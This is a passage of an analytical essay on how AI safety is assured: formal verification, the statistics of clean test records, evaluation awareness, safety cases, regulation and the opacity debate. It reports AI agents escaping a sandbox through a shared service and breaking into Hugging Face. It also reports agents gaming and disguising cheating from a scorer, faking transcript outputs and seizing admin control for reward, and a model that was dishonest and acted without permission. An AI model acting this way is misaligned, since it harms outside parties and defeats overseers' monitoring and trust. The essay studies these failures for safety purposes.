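| Second call for projects on physical systems | Cancelled it, but let existing projects finish |
| International agreement to use gatekeepers | Stopped treating it as the main goal |
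| Mathematics for Safe AI as a separate area | Merged it into a broader one in August 2026 |

The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its results so far are mostly groundwork. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in medicine supply, built mathematical models of the process, and is now working with companies to test its tools. The team is still a long way from having an AI run part of a supply chain with a proven limit on the harm it can do.

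ARIA says it chose cybersecurity because of the pace of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks. It does not mention the difficulty of modelling the world, but the choice suits Dickson's argument because software is one of the few things whose behaviour people can describe exactly. As a precedent, Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a helicopter with people on board. She expects formal methods to make scientific models of climate, epidemics and the economy more consistent and easier to audit, but doesn't propose to certify an AI that acts on them.

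ARIA is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. In September 2026 it opened a further call for software with machine-checked security proofs. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, applicants must state what they assume an attacker can do, and a separate team will attack each system after its builders have proved it secure.

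## What do developers rely on where proof is missing?

No developer has a proof that its most capable model is safe, or even a formal statement of what such a proof would have to show. Developers instead test how the model behaves, let outsiders test it, monitor it while it runs, and sometimes write down why they think this is enough. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that they provide for tests during training, before release and afterwards, and set conditions for stopping if the safeguards are too weak.

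OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and again before public release. During training, when OpenAI knows least about how a model will behave, the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring.

### What a clean test record can establish

Suppose a model fails with the same probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that n independent trials produce no failure is (1 - p)ⁿ. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

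(1 - p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about -3. A million clean trials therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate above about 3 failures per million. At that rate, a billion uses would produce about 3,000 failures. The true rate could be much lower, or zero, but a million trials can't establish that. Even if the true rate were one in a million, there would be a 37% chance of seeing no failures in a million trials.

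Trials also have to be independent. If testers run 1,000 prompts 1,000 times each, and failure depends mainly on the prompt, they have tested only 1,000 situations, and the limit is closer to 3 in 1,000.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is hard to ensure when people keep finding new uses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving some employees access to a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways the pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access.

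Developers often learn more from a failed test than from a clean one. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its internal tests. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's account, in which OpenAI's head of safety systems says the model was not always honest about what it had done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission.

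### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would elsewhere. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness, the rate at which a model showed signs of recognising a test, rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Apollo later reported 41.1% for GPT-6 Astra at one setting, but that was a different model on different tests, so the figures don't show a trend.

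If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, the trials it recognises provide no evidence about how it behaves at other times, and testers should leave them out of n. If it recognises 20.6% of a million tests, 794,000 useful trials remain, and the limit rises only from 3 to 3.8 failures per million. If it recognises 99.9% of them, only 1,000 useful trials remain, and a record with no failures is compatible with 3,000 failures per million uses. Testers may not know how many trials to leave out, because a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

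In Anthropic's blackmail test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not blackmail anyone in 180 runs. By the 3/n rule, that would put its rate of blackmail below about 1.7%. After researchers removed the patterns for recognising the test, the rate was 7%. Removing the patterns may have changed the model in other ways, so the 7% rate should not be taken as a forecast for real use. But the 1.7% limit is not a safe guide to what the model would do in a situation it thought was real.

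According to The Indian Express, OpenAI has proposed that developers track whether models recognise tests, and that they set thresholds for blocking further progress. This is sensible, but a threshold based on what models write would miss a model that recognised a test without writing that it had.

### Putting the argument in writing

A safety case connects evidence to a conclusion so others can look for weak steps. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to decisions about both developing and deploying a system.

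A safety case consists of a claim, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for claiming that a model lacks the ability to cause unacceptable harm through cyberattacks. Developers list the ways the model could help an attacker, choose test tasks to represent each one, and use the model's results on those tasks as evidence. A critic could accept every result and still object that the developers had overlooked a kind of attack, or that the model could have done better with better tools.

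This kind of argument stops working when a model becomes capable of the harm. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). For such a model, developers have to argue that it won't use its abilities harmfully, or that their safeguards will stop it if it tries, and both claims are harder to establish than a low test score.

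OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* covers this harder situation. OpenAI argues there that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. It regards full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, daily operations and investigations of incidents. For example, developers should:

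- avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its training tasks;
- use versions of the model from the same training run to attack its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it works, and repair the gaps they find;
- monitor the model live, with alerts that can pause a run before it does harm.

The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, including deployment inside the company. They also list good practices without making a complete safety case, which would have to explain why these measures together make a particular training run safe enough and what would happen if several failed at once.

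Anthropic made a similar commitment earlier. Its 2025 policy, quoted in *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans* (2025), promised an "affirmative case" that would identify the main risks from models with misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

A safety case also depends on the people who write and judge it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's published safety reports, resigned in 2026. Zvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* quotes an essay in which Robinson argues that AI companies are not being nearly careful enough and that rules will not help much without a better safety culture.

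### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. In each of the 898 tasks in the test, called ExploitGym, an agent had to turn a software weakness into a working attack. To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software from a shared internal service.

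According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model has ever solved 198 of those tasks, and some may be impossible. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. They discovered they could leave messages for one another on the shared service, and some of them reached the internet through it. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI found evidence of the connection on 20 July.

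OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another. Because one agent's discovery could reach hundreds of others, the runs were no longer independent trials, and a failure rate measured on isolated agents would have predicted the group's behavior poorly.

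The reasoning behind such a test can be written as a simple safety case. The version below is an illustration, not OpenAI's own document.

| Part | Illustrative safety case | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Testing hacking skills with fewer safeguards will not harm outsiders. | Agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| Argument | The agents cannot attack outsiders because they cannot reach the internet. | Agents reached it through the shared service. |
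| Evidence | The network settings block direct connections, and staff receive alerts about suspicious activity. | The settings left an indirect route open. Staff received alerts but did not stop the tests for good. |

The weak step was the argument. Evidence that the agents had no direct connection did not show that they had no connection at all.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also had earlier warnings and missed or failed to act on some of them. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, after agents had taken control of the shared service and overloaded it, OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed cyber tests on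 7 July. The leaders responsible for incidents did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

### What investigators learned from the text

The investigators worked mainly from the agents' messages, their recorded actions and about 1,300 transcripts that included written reasoning. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. Agents also wrote that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, so they tried to disguise their cheating. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never built that check. It would have been hard to explain the agents' efforts at disguise from their actions alone.

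OpenAI also searched the reasoning text from training. In one run that contributed to the main model behind the attack, the model increasingly probed parts of its environment that it was not supposed to use, and training sometimes rewarded this. For example, one agent had to post a message with a particular timestamp but had no proper way to set it. The agent took administrator control of its environment, changed the time and received a reward. This is good evidence of where the behavior came from, but it doesn't show what training changed inside the network.

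Even with so much text, the two reports differ about the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked in order to fool it. Both motives appear in the agents' reasoning, so the disagreement may be about which was more common.

The text was also not fully reliable. In a summary published under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that more than 7% of the transcripts contained results that agents had deliberately faked, for instance by appearing to run one command while running another. All the cases the researchers saw were small and easy to notice. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records or different kinds of tampering.

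The outside investigation also had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they say such agents are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but the researchers say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their remit did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were.

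METR wants future investigators to look further for causes. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR recommends letting them search the training data for similar incidents and, ideally, remove parts of the data to see how the model's behaviour changes. Such experiments could identify a cause in the training even if no one can read the weights.

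OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of activations and reasoning to more of the work in which its models use tools. It expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Help Net Security reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

The company also says that its current monitoring of written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company is judging in hindsight, and staff had already received an alert in June and let the test continue. In September, another agent bypassed OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, so the company paused training of its most capable models.

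### What the law asks for

Laws on advanced AI mostly require developers to document and disclose what they do about risk. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. These developers must also describe how they use outside assessors, but the act doesn't require an independent audit. Illinois lawmakers considered independent audits in SB 315.

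In the European Union, developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code, independent evaluators should test models that pose systemic risks, with some exceptions.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet the Californian and European rules. It covers released models and, in some cases, models used only internally, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. Covering internal models matters because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

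In October 2026, three US agencies published ten practices for incidents in which AI agents take significant actions without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices call for developers to have independent auditors assess their controls and to resume work only if senior leaders accept the risk. The practices are voluntary, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes.

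None of the Californian, European or federal rules requires developers to explain how a model's weights produce its behaviour. The AI Act requires documentation of a model's architecture, parameter count and training, but a developer could supply all of this without anyone understanding how the model works. The federal practices advise developers to preserve the weights as far as an investigation needs them, but not to explain what the weights do.

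## Does "nobody understands how these models work" show that AI is dangerous?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute (2023), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have signed it. One of the letter's reasons was that laboratories were building systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control."

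The letter treats understanding, prediction and control almost as one thing, but people often have one without the others. Most drivers can control a car without understanding its engine, and astronomers can predict an eclipse to the second but cannot change it. Belrose and Pope thought developers had a great deal of control over networks that nobody could explain. So the fact that nobody understands a model is not by itself evidence that nobody can control it, much less that it will do harm.

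### Five uses of the same sentence

The best-known version of this argument is in Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). Amodei contrasts language models with ordinary software. A food delivery app lets him tip the driver because a person programmed it to, but nobody programmed a language model to choose one word over another. He borrows Olah's description of such systems as grown more than built. A gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis but can't say exactly what shape the plant will take. Amodei argues that because people don't understand the mechanisms that training produces, they can't predict harmful behaviour well enough to rule it out.

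He does not claim that opacity proves danger. He thinks opacity also makes the danger hard to demonstrate, because nobody can observe deceitful thoughts inside a model. That leaves theoretical arguments, which some people find compelling and others laughable, and he sympathises with both reactions. In a footnote he adds that there was no truly compelling evidence of danger from autonomous AI at the time, and that interpretability was the most likely way to find some.

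The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made a more limited point. It says that technologists know how language models work "at a high level" but often can't explain a specific output (quoted in Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint*, 2025), and it concludes that the models are hard to predict. The passage appears under the heading of accelerating innovation. On this view, opacity is partly a commercial problem. Amodei mentions mortgage lending, where some models can't be used because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. ARI, a US policy group, went further in its comments on the plan and inferred a serious risk to national security directly from the creators' ignorance of how their models work.

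Yudkowsky and Soares drew the most alarming conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published that September. *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (Albergotti, 2025) reports their view that AI companies are building software they don't understand, by a process closer to alchemy than to science. Their argument from "growing" an AI goes a step further than Amodei's. Training rewards what a model does, so it can produce any aim that happened to accompany the rewarded behaviour. Their main comparison is with human evolution, which favoured people who sought out sugar because it provided energy. Those people's descendants invented sweeteners with no energy in them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superhuman AI to have aims similarly far from what its developers wanted, and to pursue them at humanity's expense.

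The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, makes a more restrained claim. In the passage that Computer Weekly quotes, it says that how models acquire abilities and why they behave as they do is "often difficult to predict, even for developers."

The sentence was still in use in late 2026, but its meaning had started to change. In September, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, that AI's creators can't fully control it because they don't fully understand it. They also quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had written that "no one fully understands the consequences" of AI's growing abilities. Altman's remark is about AI's effects on society, though, and someone could understand every weight in a model and still not know what it would do to the job market.

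It isn't clear how much the claim that nobody understands these models changes people's minds. *Most People Don’t Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* recommends "Powerful AIs Are Black Boxes" as a message for public campaigns. It suggests that many people are reassured by an unspoken belief that somebody understands these systems, and predicts that they would be much more concerned if they learned otherwise. This is a plausible guess, but polls showing general worry about AI don't test it.

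### The claim that the problem had been solved

In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz disputed the claim that nobody understands how these models work. In its submission to a House of Lords inquiry into language models, the firm acknowledged that supporters of AI safety rules often mention the "black box" problem, but asserted that recent advances had "resolved this issue", which ensured the integrity of open-source models. The inquiry heard 41 expert witnesses and reviewed over 900 pages of written evidence, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's report, *Large language models and generative AI*.

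Yudkowsky and Soares quote the passage in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, another page of their book's online supplement. They oppose the firm on AI policy, but the replies they collect came from people who study the question professionally. Neel Nanda said "almost any researcher in machine learning should have known" the statement was false. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who later worked on its sparse models, wrote in 2024 that it was quite accurate to say people don't understand how neural networks work.

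Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, had repeated the claim at a US Senate forum, but admitted when pressed that it wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed a version of the statement sent to the US President, said he hadn't proofread it. He called the claim "clearly incorrect," adding, "but I don't care much about that issue." As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, nobody has corrected the record with either government.

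Carmack's indifference makes some sense if the rest of the submission mattered more to him. The *written evidence on Large Language Models* from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) mostly argues that open-source AI helps academic researchers and that overbearing regulation would hold Britain back. Someone can believe both and still accept that the models are opaque. But the firm had used the opposite claim to vouch for the integrity of open models, and the claim fails most clearly there. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that no tools yet reliably detect tampering or hidden backdoors in a model, even when its weights are public.

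### Which version is true?

In November 2026 the physicist Barak Shoshany asked a university audience which groups fully understand how modern AIs work. The options ranged from computer scientists to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern neural network research. Shoshany's answer was that AIs are black boxes and no one fully understands them. Henry, who was there to give a short talk arguing that AI is not a black box, replies in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (2026) that this answer combined the claim that people can't look inside with the claim that they don't yet fully understand what they see. Only the second claim is true of someone who has the model's weights.

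Henry accepts that nobody *fully* understands these models, but considers this normal for a young science. Biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does. The same claim would be true of almost anything complicated, including the Linux kernel. Dropping "fully" to say "nobody understands how these models work" suggests that people understand nothing about them, which is false. Space Daily's *The strange truth about today's most powerful AI* (2026) makes a more useful distinction. Developers can write down a model's architecture, training procedure and training objective, but they can't completely explain how it reaches many of its answers.

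| Question about a large language model | Can its developers answer it? |
|---|---|
| What calculation does it carry out? | Yes, exactly |
| How did they train it? | Yes |
| How well does it do, on average, at tasks like the ones in their tests? | Yes, by measuring |
| Why did it give this particular answer? | Sometimes, and usually only in part |
| What will it do in conditions unlike the tests? | Mostly not until someone tries |

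The fourth row has some exceptions. In 2024 many language models answered that 9.11 was bigger than 9.9. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, looked inside a small Llama model as it made this mistake and found strong activations associated with dates, Bible verses and the attacks of 11 September. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model answered correctly. Yudkowsky praised the demonstration, then said that finding the same mistake in a five-line Python program would have been trivial.

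An accurate version of "nobody understands how these models work" would be that nobody understands a large model well enough to explain most of its answers or reliably predict what it will do in unfamiliar conditions. This is close to what Amodei and the Action Plan claim.

### From ignorance to danger

Even the accurate version doesn't imply danger. ARC has failed to explain a network with 432 weights, and that network is harmless because all it can do is pick out the second-largest of ten numbers. Physicists understand nuclear weapons very well, and the weapons are still dangerous. To get from ignorance to danger, the argument needs several more steps:

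1. Nobody can explain a model's behaviour well enough to predict what it will do in unfamiliar conditions.
2. The model is capable enough to do great harm.
3. Testing cannot make up for the missing explanation.
4. So nobody can exclude the possibility that the model has aims or habits that would lead it to do great harm.
5. Nothing else, such as isolation or outside oversight, would reliably prevent it.
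6. So nobody can be confident that the model is safe.

This is roughly Amodei's argument, and its conclusion is about confidence. To conclude that the model *will probably* do great harm, as Yudkowsky and Soares do about superhuman AI, one has to replace step 4 with the claim that training is likely to produce harmful aims. Opacity doesn't support that claim, because people who know nothing about a model's aims have no more reason to call them harmful than harmless.

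Yudkowsky and Soares seem to recognise this. If Anyone Builds It defends the idea that intelligence can be understood, but states on the same page that the book's core arguments don't depend on whether it can. They argue that people are making ever smarter machines that they don't control, and that a sufficiently smart one could kill everyone even if its workings were intelligible in principle. Their case therefore rests mainly on control and on what training tends to produce.

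**Capability.** The developers now provide much of the evidence for step 2. According to VandeHei and Allen, the big AI companies know their models can carry out potentially catastrophic cyberattacks, and signed a joint letter calling for collective action. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that agents could harm an outside company without anyone telling them to. None of this shows that a current model could threaten humanity's survival, but Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is about systems more capable than today's.

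**Testing.** Amodei compares testing a model for deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but nobody should rely on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says benchmark results alone can't reliably predict how risky or useful a model will be in practice, which it calls an "evaluation gap". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests its safety work, wrote in September 2026 that auditing models was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as interpretability-based ones.

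Henry goes too far when he writes that if a model can recognise tests, no number of passed tests proves anything. Models don't recognise every test, and a failed test can stop a release, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. Step 3 is well supported if it means that testing can't rule out rare or deliberately hidden behaviour, but it is false if it means that testing is useless.

The evidence about models' aims has changed most since Amodei wrote. In 2025 he could say that models had deceived people only in somewhat artificial experiments, apart from some real behaviour that looked vaguely like cheating on a test. Agents have since taken part in the Hugging Face break-in, and VandeHei and Allen quote one agent's reasons for joining in: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The setting was still unusual, and the agents seem to have been pursuing a good score rather than power over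 anyone. But the break-in makes it much harder to call harmful aims only a theoretical possibility. The agents' behaviour would be just as worrying if researchers could explain every weight.

The sweetener comparison is weaker support for the claim that harmful aims are *likely*. It shows that selecting for one thing can produce a desire for something else. But nobody supervised human evolution, whereas developers can test a model, find an unwanted tendency and retrain. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that retraining removes only the tendencies that show up in tests, which brings the argument back to step 3. A model can also do harm without having a real aim, as when Pomerleau's network steered towards danger because it had learned to follow grass.

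### Drugs, employees and bridges

People have relied on many things they couldn't explain, so Amodei's claim that people's ignorance of their own AI systems is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology" is hard to defend if taken literally.

It can be reasonable to trust something nobody can explain. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and nobody knew how it relieved pain until the pharmacologist John Vane worked it out in 1971. Doctors had good reason to trust it anyway, because millions of people had taken it. Regulators still approve drugs with unknown mechanisms if clinical trials show that the drugs work and are safe enough.

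The example of drugs also shows what trials need before they can establish that something is safe. A molecule acts the same way whether or not anyone is watching, and it doesn't change between the trial and the pharmacy. Companies also test a drug on a few people before they give it to many. Trials that leave out a group of patients can miss serious harm. Thalidomide, sold as a safe sedative in the late 1950s without proper testing in pregnancy, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Taking it off the market prevented further cases but couldn't undo the harm to those children.

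Employees are a closer comparison, and developers already treat models somewhat like them. VandeHei and Allen say that laboratories test a model as they would a person, by giving it a task and watching. Employers hire accountants without examining their brains. They rely instead on references, past work, the threat of dismissal, and a lifetime's experience of what people are generally like.

Scale is one reason the comparison with human employees may not carry over to AI models. An employee who makes 50 decisions a day and gets one in 10,000 badly wrong makes one bad decision every 200 working days, and colleagues can usually repair it. A model with the same error rate that handles 10 million requests a day makes 1,000 bad decisions daily. Every copy of the model also has the same weights, so an unusual request that causes one copy to fail will probably cause the others to fail too, while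 a thousand accountants are unlikely to share the same unusual weakness.

Speed also matters, because a dishonest employee usually needs months to do serious damage, which gives auditors time to notice. Nick Leeson hid his trading losses at Barings Bank for more than two years before they destroyed the bank in 1995. The attack on Hugging Face took three days. But developers can rerun a model from the same starting point, which no employer can do with a trader it suspects.

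Bridge building is the comparison that best supports doing without theory. Roman builders had no modern mechanics, and some of their stone arches are still standing. But the surviving arches don't show how many others fell, and the builders stayed close to shapes that had worked before. Failures tend to happen when a design moves away from experience faster than theory can follow, even if the designers know a lot of mechanics. The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State gave it an unusually light, narrow deck. They had allowed for the steady push of the wind but not for the wind making the deck twist, and the bridge collapsed in 1940, four months after it opened. Each new generation of AI models is more like that deck than like another Roman arch, because developers change a great deal at once in the hope of getting abilities that earlier models lacked.

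A failed bridge also affects only one river crossing. Whether an AI failure can be undone, and how far, depends on how the developer released the model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. In 2025, Amodei doubted that even companies in democracies would slow down to address a risk, because AI is worth so much money. He was too pessimistic about short pauses, since OpenAI has paused training more than once, but it did so only after agents had escaped.

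### Is it mystification?

Some people think that saying "nobody understands how these models work" makes software sound like magic. IBM's *What does AI look like?* (2026) follows a writer with no technical training who asks ChatGPT what AI looks like and concludes that it is a set of giant spreadsheets, though he notes that no spreadsheet had ever talked to him before. He also argues that people can see inside a language model, despite the "black box" label. This usefully corrects the idea that a model is hidden from its makers.

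Yudkowsky and Soares have a good answer to the stronger claim that there is nothing mysterious about a model, since engineers know every operation it performs. The differential in a car lets the two wheels on an axle turn at different speeds. A lecture on quantum fields may be true, but it won't tell someone how the differential's gears do this. Describing a language model as multiplication and addition is also accurate, but it doesn't explain how the model works.

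Others suspect that the claim is a sales pitch. Xataka's *Lo más inquietante de la IA* suggests that Anthropic may gain from making AI seem mysterious and powerful, because a company that says it can control such a technology then looks more valuable. Xataka still concludes that the claim is probably true. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, says much the same as Amodei. Motives are a poor guide here in any case, since Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, also had a financial interest in saying the problem was solved.

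### Trusting institutions instead

According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), an earlier column in the same series, no AI company disputes that the models are opaque, but the companies answer step 5 by arguing that people can tame or trust a technology without fully understanding it. Passengers trust an airline, though hardly any of them understand a jet engine, because inspectors can ground its aircraft and investigators publish the causes of crashes.

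Drug regulation is a better precedent for large language models than aviation is. Airline passengers rely on experts who can explain the engine, but no such expert exists for a large language model. After thalidomide, governments demanded stronger evidence from trials and kept the power to refuse a drug. They did not insist on knowing how a drug worked, and the system has still kept many dangerous drugs off the market.

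AI has only parts of such a system. VandeHei and Allen complain that US companies are racing ahead without required oversight from any federal agency or outside experts. State and European rules require some disclosure, but nobody has to convince an American regulator that a new model is safe before releasing it. Semgrep wants independent auditors and standards for recording where a model came from, like those that already exist for ordinary software. Amodei also favours making companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability. He opposed requiring them to examine their models' internals, at least for now, because the methods were so immature that it wasn't clear what a law should require.
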